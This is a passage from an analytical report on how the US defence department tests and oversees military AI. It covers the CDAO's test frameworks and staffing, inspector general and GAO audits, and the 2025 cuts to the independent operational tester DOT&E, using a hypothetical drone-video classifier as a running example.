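For the classifier, a programme office would begin with the model framework, which covers data quality, bias, resilience and drift. The CDAO was also building a standalone set of software tools for this stage, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, starting with tools for image classification and object detection. An engineer could use one tool to divide the footage into training, validation and test sets, another to look for frames that people had probably mislabelled, and a third to alter the images to imitate real conditions and sensors. Testing on the altered images might show that the classifier finds only 45% of vehicle frames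 in haze.

The programme would next connect the classifier to the analysts' ground station and check that the two work together reliably and securely. In trials with analysts, testers would assess how much the analysts trust the flags and whether the extra information overloads them. The operational framework adds representative missions and a realistic adversary, who might cover the trucks with nets.

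The most useful result of testing may be a better classifier. The briefing advised programmes to use test results to decide which data to collect and label next. Engineers might, for example, film more trucks in haze. It also warned programmes to save some data, because they would "almost certainly" get their first split between training and test data wrong, and their first metrics too.

The frameworks are guidance, so the programme manager could also read the result for haze and field the classifier anyway. Testers need a rule to cite when they argue with a programme manager about a deadline. The CDAO's team seems to have understood this, since its briefing promised, under the heading "Negotiating", to strengthen testers' position "by implementing best practices as policy".

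The Responsible AI Toolkit was optional too. Craig Martell (2024), then head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that the toolkit provided "a voluntary process" for checking and improving how well a project follows the AI Ethical Principles and best practices. The classifier's programme office might record a risk at the outset, such as analysts relying too heavily on the flags, then track it through development and return to it after the user trials. Martell expected the toolkit to increase users' trust and so help "unlock more capability", which made it part of the case for adoption as well as a safeguard.

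The department deliberately left the decision to programmes. GAO describes a 2022 plan that gave the CDAO a central role in Responsible AI guidance and left the components to carry it out. There are practical reasons for this, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and the people who run a programme know far more about its missions than a central office does.

Like the CDAO, the research and engineering office was a central source of advice. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense (2025) warned that traditional comprehensive testing was "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Now that both offices answer to Michael, he could have them write one set of methods. That would spare programmes some confusion, but they could still ignore the methods unless he also made them policy.

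### Early involvement, or a superior who must deliver

The best argument for shared leadership is that testers close to the developers can find faults such as the haze problem early. The CDAO's testers called this "shift left", meaning testing earlier in the project timeline, and the JAIC's test harness shows how it could work. A shared superior can also pay for tools that many programmes need. The CDAO said in its briefing that the services lacked expertise and central investment, and its common test tools were meant to make up for both.

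The objection concerns what happens when the classifier is due and the testers still don't like it. Martell told the subcommittee that most offices of the CDAO's rank concentrate on policy, whereas his had "not only to lead and oversee, but to do and deliver". He spoke of "fielding to learn", and acknowledged an "inherent tension" between preparing to "fight tonight" and getting it "done right". Someone responsible for both oversight and delivery may make sensible compromises, but that person is the testers' superior and also has to explain a missed delivery to Congress.

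Martell reported that the CDAO's new Cyber Assurance Office had granted eleven authorities to operate in four months, all for the CDAO's own products, and said this had improved security and cut costs. Fast approvals can still be careful, but he did not report how many requests the office refused, which would have been better evidence of how strict its reviewers were.

Martell also described Smart Sensor, a CDAO project much like the classifier, which puts software on an MQ-9 Reaper drone to detect objects in its video. The project had done development flight tests and a limited operational assessment during a deployment in the Pacific. He said that some objectives needed more work and that the project was on track for the Marine Corps. The subcommittee learned of these shortfalls from the head of the organisation developing the system, and he didn't say what they were.

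The pressure to deliver has grown more explicit since then. The CDAO's 2026 mission page, *Organization*, lists speed first among three priorities and refers to "taking calculated risks". It lists trust third, although it also describes technology as useless without trust. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, to speed up adoption. The division was also supposed to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". Staff working for an office that wanted fewer barriers could therefore have had to judge whether a testing rule was a safeguard or a barrier.

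Shanahan, who had testers working for him as the JAIC's first director, warned about this kind of pressure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said fear of losing to China could lead the department to field systems too quickly and discover their faults on the battlefield.

The 2022 merger does not explain this conflict of interest well, because the JAIC's testers already worked for a director who had to deliver AI. The merger kept that arrangement and gave the assurance staff a larger role in policy. It also took no power away from testers in the Army or Navy, over whom the JAIC had no veto either. The 2025 chart is better evidence of a weaker position, but it can't show whether anyone overruled a tester. The documents do establish that early access and any protection for a tester who reported bad news depended on the goodwill of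 the head of the office.

Testers can have both early access to a system and a reporting line that bypasses its developers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior official for AI testing who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have enough money and authority to change practice across the service. It also welcomed a 2022 decision to have a serving commander double as chief of AI testing for the Air Force's own data and AI office. The CDAO's charter has no such post. It names a principal deputy and a senior acquisition executive and leaves other positions to the head of the office, who can move or eliminate the chief of assurance post without amending the charter.

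## What do audits and staffing records show about its assurance work?

Because the charter protects no assurance post, the strength of the CDAO's assurance work depends on how many people do it and what authority they have in practice. The public evidence comes from the department's inspector general, GAO and press reports about departures. It shows that the office took years to define its own role and had few people working on Responsible AI. It doesn't show how well the office tests AI, which no public audit appears to have examined.

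### The overdue charter

The inspector general's main report on the office, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), covers only how well the CDAO developed AI strategy and policy, although its full title refers to both governance and acquisition. When DoD OIG announced the work in January 2024, it also planned to assess how well the office acquired and developed AI products. The evaluators later dropped that part because they said strategy and policy needed action, and said they would consider evaluating the rest separately.

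Until June 2024, the auditors read memos, drafts and correspondence, and interviewed officials from the CDAO, the Chief Information Officer's staff, the department's privacy and civil liberties office, and the administrative office that helps issue charters. The list of interviewees includes no test organisation and none of the armed services, which run many of the department's AI programmes.

The evaluators found that the charter Hicks wanted by 1 June 2022 and the plan to carry out the department's 2023 AI adoption strategy were both still drafts two years after that date. More than 60 official documents still named the JAIC or one of the other three merged organisations as their owner, and the CDAO's draft policies would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's staff also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried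 that their jobs overlapped.

An Army tester who wanted to know in 2023 whether the CDAO could require a haze test for the drone-video classifier would have found one sentence about assurance policy in a 2022 memo, and perhaps some older rules issued in the name of an office that no longer existed. The evaluators did not look into cases like this and mentioned testing only in passing, when they described the adoption strategy's plan for regular feedback among developers, users and test experts.

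Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination the charter needed across the department and on a shortage of policy staff in the administrative office, so the delay was partly outside the CDAO's control. It is poor evidence that the CDAO put deployment ahead of testing, because the charter would also have settled the CDAO's authority to buy and deliver systems.

John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, replied in September 2024 without accepting or rejecting the recommendations, but he disputed some of the findings. He wrote that the office already had guidance for carrying out the strategy, had emailed it to data leaders across the department, and was following it. He considered the signed strategy sufficient approval. He dated the email to March 2023, eight months before the strategy came out. GAO dates the guidance to March 2024, which is more plausible.

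Turner conceded that the evaluators had made "a credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he wanted them to attribute this to the department's "organizationally siloed structure". They refused because they had gathered no evidence for that explanation. The defence was awkward for the CDAO because Hicks had created the office partly to break down those silos.

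The inspector general closed one recommendation after the CDAO submitted its finished guidance. Hicks signed the charter four days after the report came out. David Edwards, an evaluations director in the inspector general's office, told Federal News Network that the evaluation had helped get the charter "across the finish line". A companion instruction, meant to explain the department's data and AI activities in more detail, was still in draft.

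The department still hasn't finished this work. GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations from its 2022 review of the department's AI strategies. The open one asks the department to define who is responsible for what when its components work together on AI. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they were still coordinating a revised charter and a companion document on roles, and expected to finish by April 2027, which would be almost five years after Hicks's original deadline. The 2025 move reopened a charter that was only nine months old, which contributed to this later delay.

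### The question the inspector general dropped

The abandoned half of the evaluation, on how the CDAO bought and built AI products, would have been more useful for judging its testing. Evaluators could have asked who tested each product, what they found, and whether a bad result ever changed a delivery date. Edwards said his office planned to examine AI acquisition and development later, and that its work for 2025 would include Maven and Replicator, the department's effort to field large numbers of drones quickly.

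The same inspector general, which adopted DoW OIG as a secondary title in 2025, issued the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* in February 2026. The agency analyses satellite and aerial imagery. The report is classified, and the public can learn only that it contains one recommendation, which is also classified and remains open.

In DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced in June, evaluators will check the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the one on the CDAO. They may revise that objective, but as announced it doesn't bring back the question about acquiring and developing AI products.

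DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) comes closest to an evaluation of a CDAO product. The auditors examined whether CDAO ensured that data entering Advana from other systems was reliable. They left out financial data, which an outside accounting firm checks every year. They assessed 20 controls from a federal security standard and looked closely at three of the 387 non-financial systems that feed the platform.

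They found that the CDAO had connected 78 of those systems, about a fifth, without a written agreement on how to share the data. For 26 of the 29 users with special access, the request form did not properly support that access. The office ran platform-wide checks on whether incoming financial data was complete and valid, but it left checks of non-financial data to the people who owned or used it. It also did not automatically tell system owners when a transfer failed.

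These faults could cause errors in an AI model that uses the platform. If a depot's ammunition counts failed to arrive, for example, a forecasting model might treat the blanks as zeros and predict a shortage. The auditors did not test any models, so they couldn't say whether this had happened. But data quality comes first in the CDAO's own advice on testing models, and the office had not followed that advice on one of its main platforms.

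CDAO officials said they hadn't thought the standard applied to every source system, and that high turnover and staff shortages had also contributed. A deputy to Michael replied to the audit on the CDAO's behalf, but the inspector general considered ten of the twelve recommendations unresolved after the reply. The deputy refused to arrange agreements for all 78 systems, saying the CDAO would reduce, over two years, the number that needed them. The deputy also argued that more than 10,000 users could manage interfaces, too many for the office to review. The auditors answered that they had asked only about the 29 users with security-related powers.

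The dispute shows that auditors can find a fault in a CDAO product without being able to make the office fix it. The office did better with financial data. The Department of War announced that Advana's successor, the War Data Platform, had received a clean audit opinion on its controls over data for financial statements. The CDAO can evidently meet a demanding standard when auditors return every year and the department's accounts depend on the result, but no comparable annual audit covers its AI testing.

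The department may also be losing what it learns from individual purchases. In a GAO review of AI buying across the government, its officials said their policies did not require them to collect lessons, such as which contract terms on testing had worked.

### GAO's review of Responsible AI

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is more relevant to assurance. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to review how the department carried out and oversaw its Responsible AI guidance. According to GAO, a 2021 memo set out six broad tenets for Responsible AI, and the department's 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

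According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO worked on the review from September 2024 to October 2026. Ten components, including the armed services, three defence agencies and two combatant commands, each answered GAO's survey questions about one use of AI. GAO warned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. CDAO officials told GAO that the department probably had more than the 378 uses it had reported, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

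Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. The answers about individual systems were less reassuring:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

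If the classifier were one of those three systems, the first warning that it failed in snow might come from an analyst who happened to notice a missed convoy. However, someone may have planned monitoring without the survey respondent knowing about it.

According to Bot Mutiny, some components also had practical difficulties. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much military work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Filling every post at the CDAO wouldn't solve the Air Force's problem unless contracts also required more disclosure.

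According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so it closed on the day Feinberg moved the CDAO under Research and Engineering. The answers therefore describe the department before the move, although GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026.

### Three people in ten posts

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three of them, a figure Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

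With three people for 378 known uses of AI, the division has 126 uses per person, whereas a full team of ten would have had about 38. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the department leaves most of the work to its components and doesn't expect the division to review every system. But three people can't give much help to a programme office that has never planned a trial of an AI system. In April 2026, four years after the department issued the plan, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still incomplete, according to CDAO records.

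The figure is less informative about testers. The CDAO's 2025 organisation chart apparently separates Responsible AI from assurance, so the ten posts probably don't include everyone who wrote test guidance or built test tools. The seven vacancies also don't show that seven people left, because some of the posts may have been empty since 2023, and press accounts of GAO's findings give no earlier count.

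CDAO officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after the August 2025 move. This is the most direct public evidence that the reorganisation weakened the CDAO's safeguards, though it concerns hiring and doesn't show that anyone overruled a tester. The department had also frozen most civilian hiring in 2025, which may explain some of the vacancies. It still took on some 30,000 people for jobs exempt from the freeze, according to Defense One, but whether the Responsible AI posts were exempt is not public.

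Two other parts of the CDAO have a role in Responsible AI. Officials told GAO that the Policy Branch was using "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies to compare uses of AI with existing policy and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. Another branch planned to collect lessons from across the department. This work could partly make up for the Responsible AI Division's small size, although much of it was still only planned.

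### Why the coordinating council stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for this work since May 2021, before the merger. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they had problems the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight system, struggled to find out what other components did.

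The council was mainly a place to share methods and problems. If the Navy had worked out how to test an image classifier in haze, the Army could have heard about it there and copied the trial. When the council lapsed, components lost that help, but they probably didn't lose a barrier to fielding, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the council could hold a system back.

The move under Research and Engineering can't have caused the lapse, because the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary throughout the months when the council did not meet. Reporting to such a senior official had not prevented the lapse either. The council resumed meeting in the month of the move, but the move may not have been the reason. GAO was questioning components about Responsible AI that summer, which may have prompted the CDAO to reconvene the council.

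CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. Both sound more like safeguards than products, so their explanation suggests that a small staff was moving from one kind of assurance work to another. That would be a staff shortage rather than subordination to deployment, although a leader who cared more about assurance might have fixed the shortage.

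A less flattering explanation is that the leaders of the CDAO, which both delivers and oversees AI, may well have given more attention to new teams than to a council with no deadline. According to DefenseScoop, the office was reorganising around the end of 2024 to make room for these teams, including an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell and another for accelerating command-and-control software. The timing fits this explanation, but no public record shows the office moving people or money from Responsible AI to the new teams.

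The council also had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again". GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department accepted both recommendations in an email, but GAO lists them as open and EconoTimes reported no completion date. The CDAO could write the charter in a few weeks, but the staffing needs are harder to address because the office has said it probably won't hire the seven people involved.

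### Who left in 2025

The CDAO lost many of its senior people before the move. *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, published by DefenseScoop, reports a stream of departures that officials described in spring 2025. Some left through the Trump administration's programmes to shrink the workforce, and others simply chose to go. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis". A defence official replied that many of the changes were part of "continuous improvements" in matching staff to the office's work.

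The table lists the losses that became public. It also includes the technology directorate, which the office closed in a later round of savings.

| Post or unit | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Acting deputy for acquisition and assurance | Purchasing and assurance | Bonnie Evangelista left |
| Deputy for mission analytics | Delivery | Garrett Berntsen left |
| Deputy for advanced command-and-control acceleration | Delivery | Jock Padgett left |
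| Head of the Global Information Dominance Experiments | Trying out software in military exercises | Matt Strohmeyer left |
| Defense Digital Service | Delivery | Director Jennifer Hay and her team left |
| Technology directorate | Technical leadership | Closed |

Most of these people worked on delivery. Evangelista is the only one whose title mentioned assurance, and she was also responsible for purchasing. Danny Holtzman later took over her post. The list is a poor guide to the overall pattern of departures because reporters notice senior officials. They probably would not have covered the resignations of two engineers who built test tools, even if both had left in the same month.

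Delivery and testing can also be hard to separate. Strohmeyer's experiments let military users try software in realistic conditions and find its faults, so losing Strohmeyer may have weakened the office's testing as much as its ability to deliver.

Budget documents revealed that the CDAO had closed its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*, a CDAO official said the closure had "minimal mission impact" because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff. That may be true, but the official wouldn't say where the directorate's people, duties and money had gone, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had supported testing.

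### Did assurance lose more than delivery?

Public figures do not show whether the CDAO protected its delivery teams while its assurance teams shrank, which would be good evidence of subordination. Checking this would require the number of authorised and filled posts in each directorate at two dates, such as January 2025 and January 2026. The CDAO did not tell DefenseScoop how many of its employees had accepted the government's offers to leave.

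The department's civilian workforce fell 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the seven empty posts out of ten at the Responsible AI Division, because it measures employees lost over time rather than posts empty on one date. The division could have had seven empty posts without losing anyone if those posts had never been filled.

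Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 at DOT&E, the department's independent operational tester. No comparable before-and-after figures exist for the testers inside the CDAO.

Delivery teams appear to have been short of people too. The auditors heard about turnover and shortages on Advana, one of the office's biggest products. In November 2026 an anonymous source told Vincent that the director of the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI software, no longer held the job, and that several other senior posts were empty. An office determined to put delivery first would presumably have filled these posts before any others. But it may have tried and failed, since good engineers can find work elsewhere, so the vacancies don't show what its priorities were.

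The department may not be able to make the comparison itself. In a 2023 review, GAO found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for defining that workforce and set a timeline, and that the department's personnel chief make its staffing plans consistent. All three recommendations were still open in the latest update, though the department had partly carried out the one on staffing plans.

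The department had promised to attach AI job codes to positions by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but it said it needed more money to do so. Job codes could at least show how many people the department employs in each kind of AI work. A separate code for testers would let Congress see whether their numbers were falling faster than those of developers.

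## What happened to the independent operational tester?

The empty Responsible AI posts at the CDAO would matter less if a strong tester outside the CDAO were checking its products. DOT&E is the obvious candidate because it has never belonged to the CDAO or to Research and Engineering. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E's civilian posts cut by at least two-thirds, and by early 2026 the office had regained only some of them.

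### The Director's duties

DOT&E has the most power over major programmes, where it must approve the operational test plan and report to Congress before full production. The U.S. Code also contains rules to keep these tests realistic and impartial. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. DOT&E's director decides how many copies of the system the department must buy for testing. Simulation alone doesn't count as the required test, so if the drone-video classifier were part of a major weapon programme, testing it with a simulated drone flying over simulated trucks would not be enough.

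Some of the Director's rights extend beyond major programmes. Under the U.S. Code, the Director monitors all operational testing in the department, can send observers to any of it, and has access to any records the job requires. The Director can also designate a smaller acquisition programme as a major one, which makes it subject to the approval and reporting rules. Congress weakened this option for new software in December 2025, when it created the alternative test pathway. For other programmes, DOT&E's oversight of AI depends partly on whether the office chooses to examine them, which requires staff.

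### What the AI manual adds

Manual 5000.101, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, sets out how operational testers should test systems that contain AI. They must hold back an independent test set and examine how the developer built the model. The Department of Defense requires each test strategy to include a data card, which records where the data came from and how people labelled it, and a model card, which describes what the model can and can't do. Testers also help the programme manager write contract terms that give testers access to the training data, the trained model and its settings, which a company may otherwise withhold.

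Testers must then decide what would make the test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, since a model tends to do well on pictures that resemble those it learned from. It also suggests checking combinations of conditions. For example, the test footage might include snow, dusk and camouflage nets but no frame with all three, although a winter convoy could easily combine them.

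Testers must also evaluate the consequences of the model's errors. After fielding, they support monitoring, which can include automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version if an update makes the model worse. The manual sets no minimum performance level. Each programme sets its own, so a programme with low requirements can meet them with a poor model.

DOT&E decides whether to grant exceptions to the manual only for systems on its oversight list. For other systems, the services and agencies mostly have to enforce the manual on themselves.

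### Which AI systems fall outside its reach

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, yet it tells testers to plan for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical output that generative models are known for.

For a project as small as the classifier, DOT&E could observe the tests and read the results, but could not insist on approving the test plan unless the Director designated the programme as major.

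How the department buys a system also affects DOT&E's role. If it rents a chatbot by subscription, there is no small first batch and no later decision on full production, so the law's main deadline for a DOT&E report never arrives. The law also defines operational testing as the testing of weapons, equipment and munitions for use in combat. Software that helps officers draft memos hardly fits that definition, even if a million people use it.

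DOT&E also oversees few middle-tier programmes, which skip some of the usual acquisition steps to field equipment faster. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them, but Defense News reports that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes.

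### The order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth set out the cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He ordered DOT&E to drop those functions and to work within new limits:

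- 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff
- no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of civil servants
- no contractor support after seven days, though the office could ask for some again after 60 days

Civilians without one of the 30 posts were to receive layoff notices within a week. Hegseth put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

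He claimed that this would save more than $300 million a year. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the office cost roughly $377 million to run, so a saving of that size would leave it about $77 million. Capaccio reported in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that Congress's 2026 spending agreement provided $336 million for test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The figures may not cover exactly the same work, but even the White House's request is hard to reconcile with a saving of $300 million.

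The department has not published the review behind the order. In a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for the studies that supported the cuts and the savings estimate. They noted that Quade had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was involved in the review.

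### The loss of the Institute for Defense Analyses

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded non-profit research organisation, did much of DOT&E's technical work. CBS News reported that within days of the order, IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the department was "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E and warned that the institute couldn't keep all its employees.

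The institute also managed the department's raw test data. GAO found that the work stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months, roughly as long as the office had to wait before it could request contractors again. The remaining action officers were then taking over programmes from colleagues who had lost their jobs, and an officer who inherited a partly tested drone might have been unable to look up its earlier results.

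In December 2025 Congress gave the Director explicit authority to hire research centres of this kind to help plan tests, analyse data and draft reports. The amended law, in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to provide enough money for the contracts. GAO also raised the question for Congress of whether the department needs its own store of digital test data so that it no longer relies on a contractor's.

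### How large was the cut?

GAO reported on the reorganisation on 30 June 2026. The table gives its figures for authorised civilian posts, with totals added. The figures include administrative staff but no military personnel.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
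| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Press reports give higher figures for the office's size before the cuts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* put the workforce at 94 employees, CBS News counted 118 civilians, and Defense News, drawing on GAO's report, gave 126 authorised civilian posts.

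The sources probably counted different things. Defense One's 94 may be the number of people working there, which is usually lower than the number of authorised posts. The gap between 89 and 126 is harder to explain, because both figures come from GAO. The table omits a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished, so its posts may account for some of the missing 37.

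All four sources report that the order left 30 civilian posts. That is a cut of about 66% on GAO's table and 76% from the starting figure of 126. Defense One's headline says Hegseth halved the staff, but it compares 94 employees with a new total of 45 that includes 15 military staff. GAO's table also lists 45 posts for January 2026, but those are all civilian, so the matching totals don't mean that the office stayed the same size.

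After the partial recovery, cyber assessment had nearly all its posts back by January 2026, while land warfare had about a quarter. Cyber testers can check whether an intruder could tamper with the classifier, but other testers have to check whether it can detect trucks in haze.

Abolishing the policy and emerging technologies directorate may matter more for AI than the total. Judging by its name, the directorate would have been a natural place to write the missing test procedures for generative AI. Other staff could have taken on that work, but they already had more programmes to cover.

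DOT&E also replaced its deputy directors with lower-ranking action officers, who did the deputies' work on top of their own. The deputies had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, whose members Defense News describes as roughly equal in standing to two-star generals. A lower-ranking official may find it harder to get a general to listen when a test was inadequate. The current Director told GAO that he was working to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts.

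GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but it also reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Having fewer secure workspaces also made it harder for them to oversee classified work.

### The shorter oversight list

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. In the previous four years it had stayed between 237 and 266. POGO counted fewer programmes, with a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because it compared different editions of the list or left out programmes under live-fire oversight only. By either count, DOT&E removed more than a third of its programmes.

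The staff cuts don't explain all of the removals. Defense News reports that GAO found some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or merged, and that DOT&E had decided others no longer needed oversight. Those decisions are the hardest to interpret, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has a strong reason to decide that a programme no longer needs oversight. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth what part the staff cuts had played, and whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove.

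DOT&E had fewer programmes to oversee after the order, but more for each authorised civilian post. According to GAO's figures, the ratio rose from about three programmes per post before the order to nearly four in January 2026. This is a rough measure of workload because it includes administrative staff, leaves out military staff and counts all programmes equally, although an aircraft carrier takes far more work than a radio.

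The change made DOT&E less likely to take on optional work. Hegseth had told the office to stick to functions required by law. The law allows the Director to designate a small AI programme as a major one but doesn't require it. An action officer with unfamiliar programmes to learn has little reason to suggest adding the classifier.

### Second opinions and safety

The department's strongest argument is that DOT&E duplicates the services' work. The services conduct operational tests and write the first evaluations, and DOT&E then produces its own assessment of the same system. If the two usually agree, the second assessment costs money and may take time without changing much. Hegseth said in a video that the reorganisation would make testing more efficient "so that warfighters get what they need faster", Defense One reported.

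He made a broader argument in a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay does have a downside for troops. While a unit waits a year for a better-tested classifier, its analysts have to watch the footage by eye, and they also miss trucks when they are tired.

A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have their own robust test organisations. The official would have worried more if the order had changed test standards, which it didn't appear to do. On this view, DOT&E's second opinions might get worse without putting troops in much more danger.

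That reassurance depends on the services keeping their testers, but Warren and Norcross's letter refers to the services reducing their test capabilities. The reassurance also predates December 2025, when Congress exempted programmes on the new software pathway from the initial operational test.

Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. He called it "an enormous job, especially the annual report", which ran to 498 pages for 2024, according to CBS News. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the department would eventually waste far more on faulty weapons than it saved, and would endanger troops. That prediction is plausible, but it is too early to check.

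Members of Congress from both parties criticised the move. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging". The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, said he had questions about the wisdom of a change that would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". Ken Calvert, the Republican in charge of defence spending in the House, told Bloomberg that the decision was "surprising".

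Congress also asked the department to send, within 60 days of the 2026 spending act, a detailed report on the effects of the cuts. The department had not sent it as of May 2026. The request appeared in a statement accompanying the act, and Capaccio notes that such language isn't legally binding.

GAO's evidence supports the critics on capacity but doesn't settle the argument about safety. Action officers told GAO that the loss of staff and expertise had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They are well placed to judge, though they have an interest in a larger office. Defense News pointed out that GAO had identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. Confirmed cases may be slow to appear because the office had to cut back on finding and recording such faults.

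### Fewer public reports

DOT&E's public reports had been one of its main strengths. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Director Amy Henninger ordered the removal, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel in *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

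The concern has some basis, since AI can collate thousands of pages far faster than a human analyst. But POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew a report's web address could still open it on the same website. POGO also cited a law requiring the department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public site.

The Director must still send Congress a report, including an unclassified version. The public has lost more than Congress has, because outside researchers, journalists and companies can no longer count on being able to read DOT&E's findings. If a future report covered the classifier's failures in haze, an engineer at a rival company might never learn about them.

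### Was this an effect of the merger?

The merger that created the CDAO did not cause these cuts. DOT&E was not one of the merged offices, and Hegseth ordered the cuts eleven weeks before Feinberg placed the CDAO under Research and Engineering. The two decisions may share a cause, since each man justified his as a way to field systems faster.

Hegseth weakened DOT&E without changing its reporting line or legal powers. The Director remained independent of Michael and could still take concerns directly to the Secretary. But the Secretary controlled the office's staff and money, and the legal requirement that the Director have "sufficient professional staff" did not prevent the staff cut. Congress has since strengthened the rules on funding but has not set a minimum number of staff.

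Congress may also have added some pressure towards speed by giving the Director a new duty to support the acquisition system's objectives. An early version of the legislation, *HR 3838* (2025), paired changes to the Director's duties with language about "expeditiously providing" the armed forces with what they need.

The cuts nevertheless matter for the CDAO because they weakened a check that Michael doesn't control. If he overruled his own testers' objections about how the classifier performs in snow, DOT&E could still ask for the data, send an observer to the next trial and tell the Secretary what it found. But it could do this only if someone there knew the classifier existed and had time to look at it.

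It is unclear how much protection DOT&E gave before 2025. Few small AI projects were likely to reach its oversight list even when it was fully staffed, and its AI manual was less than six months old when the cuts began. The loss is probably greater for AI built into aircraft, ships and missiles, which DOT&E was already overseeing as major programmes.

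## Which testing rules can now be waived, and which are fixed in law?

Hegseth could cut DOT&E's staff, but only Congress can change its legal powers. The department wrote most of the detailed rules on testing AI itself, so it can set them aside. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. He put Michael, who also has to get AI into use across the department, in charge of setting it up.

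### Speed as the measure of success

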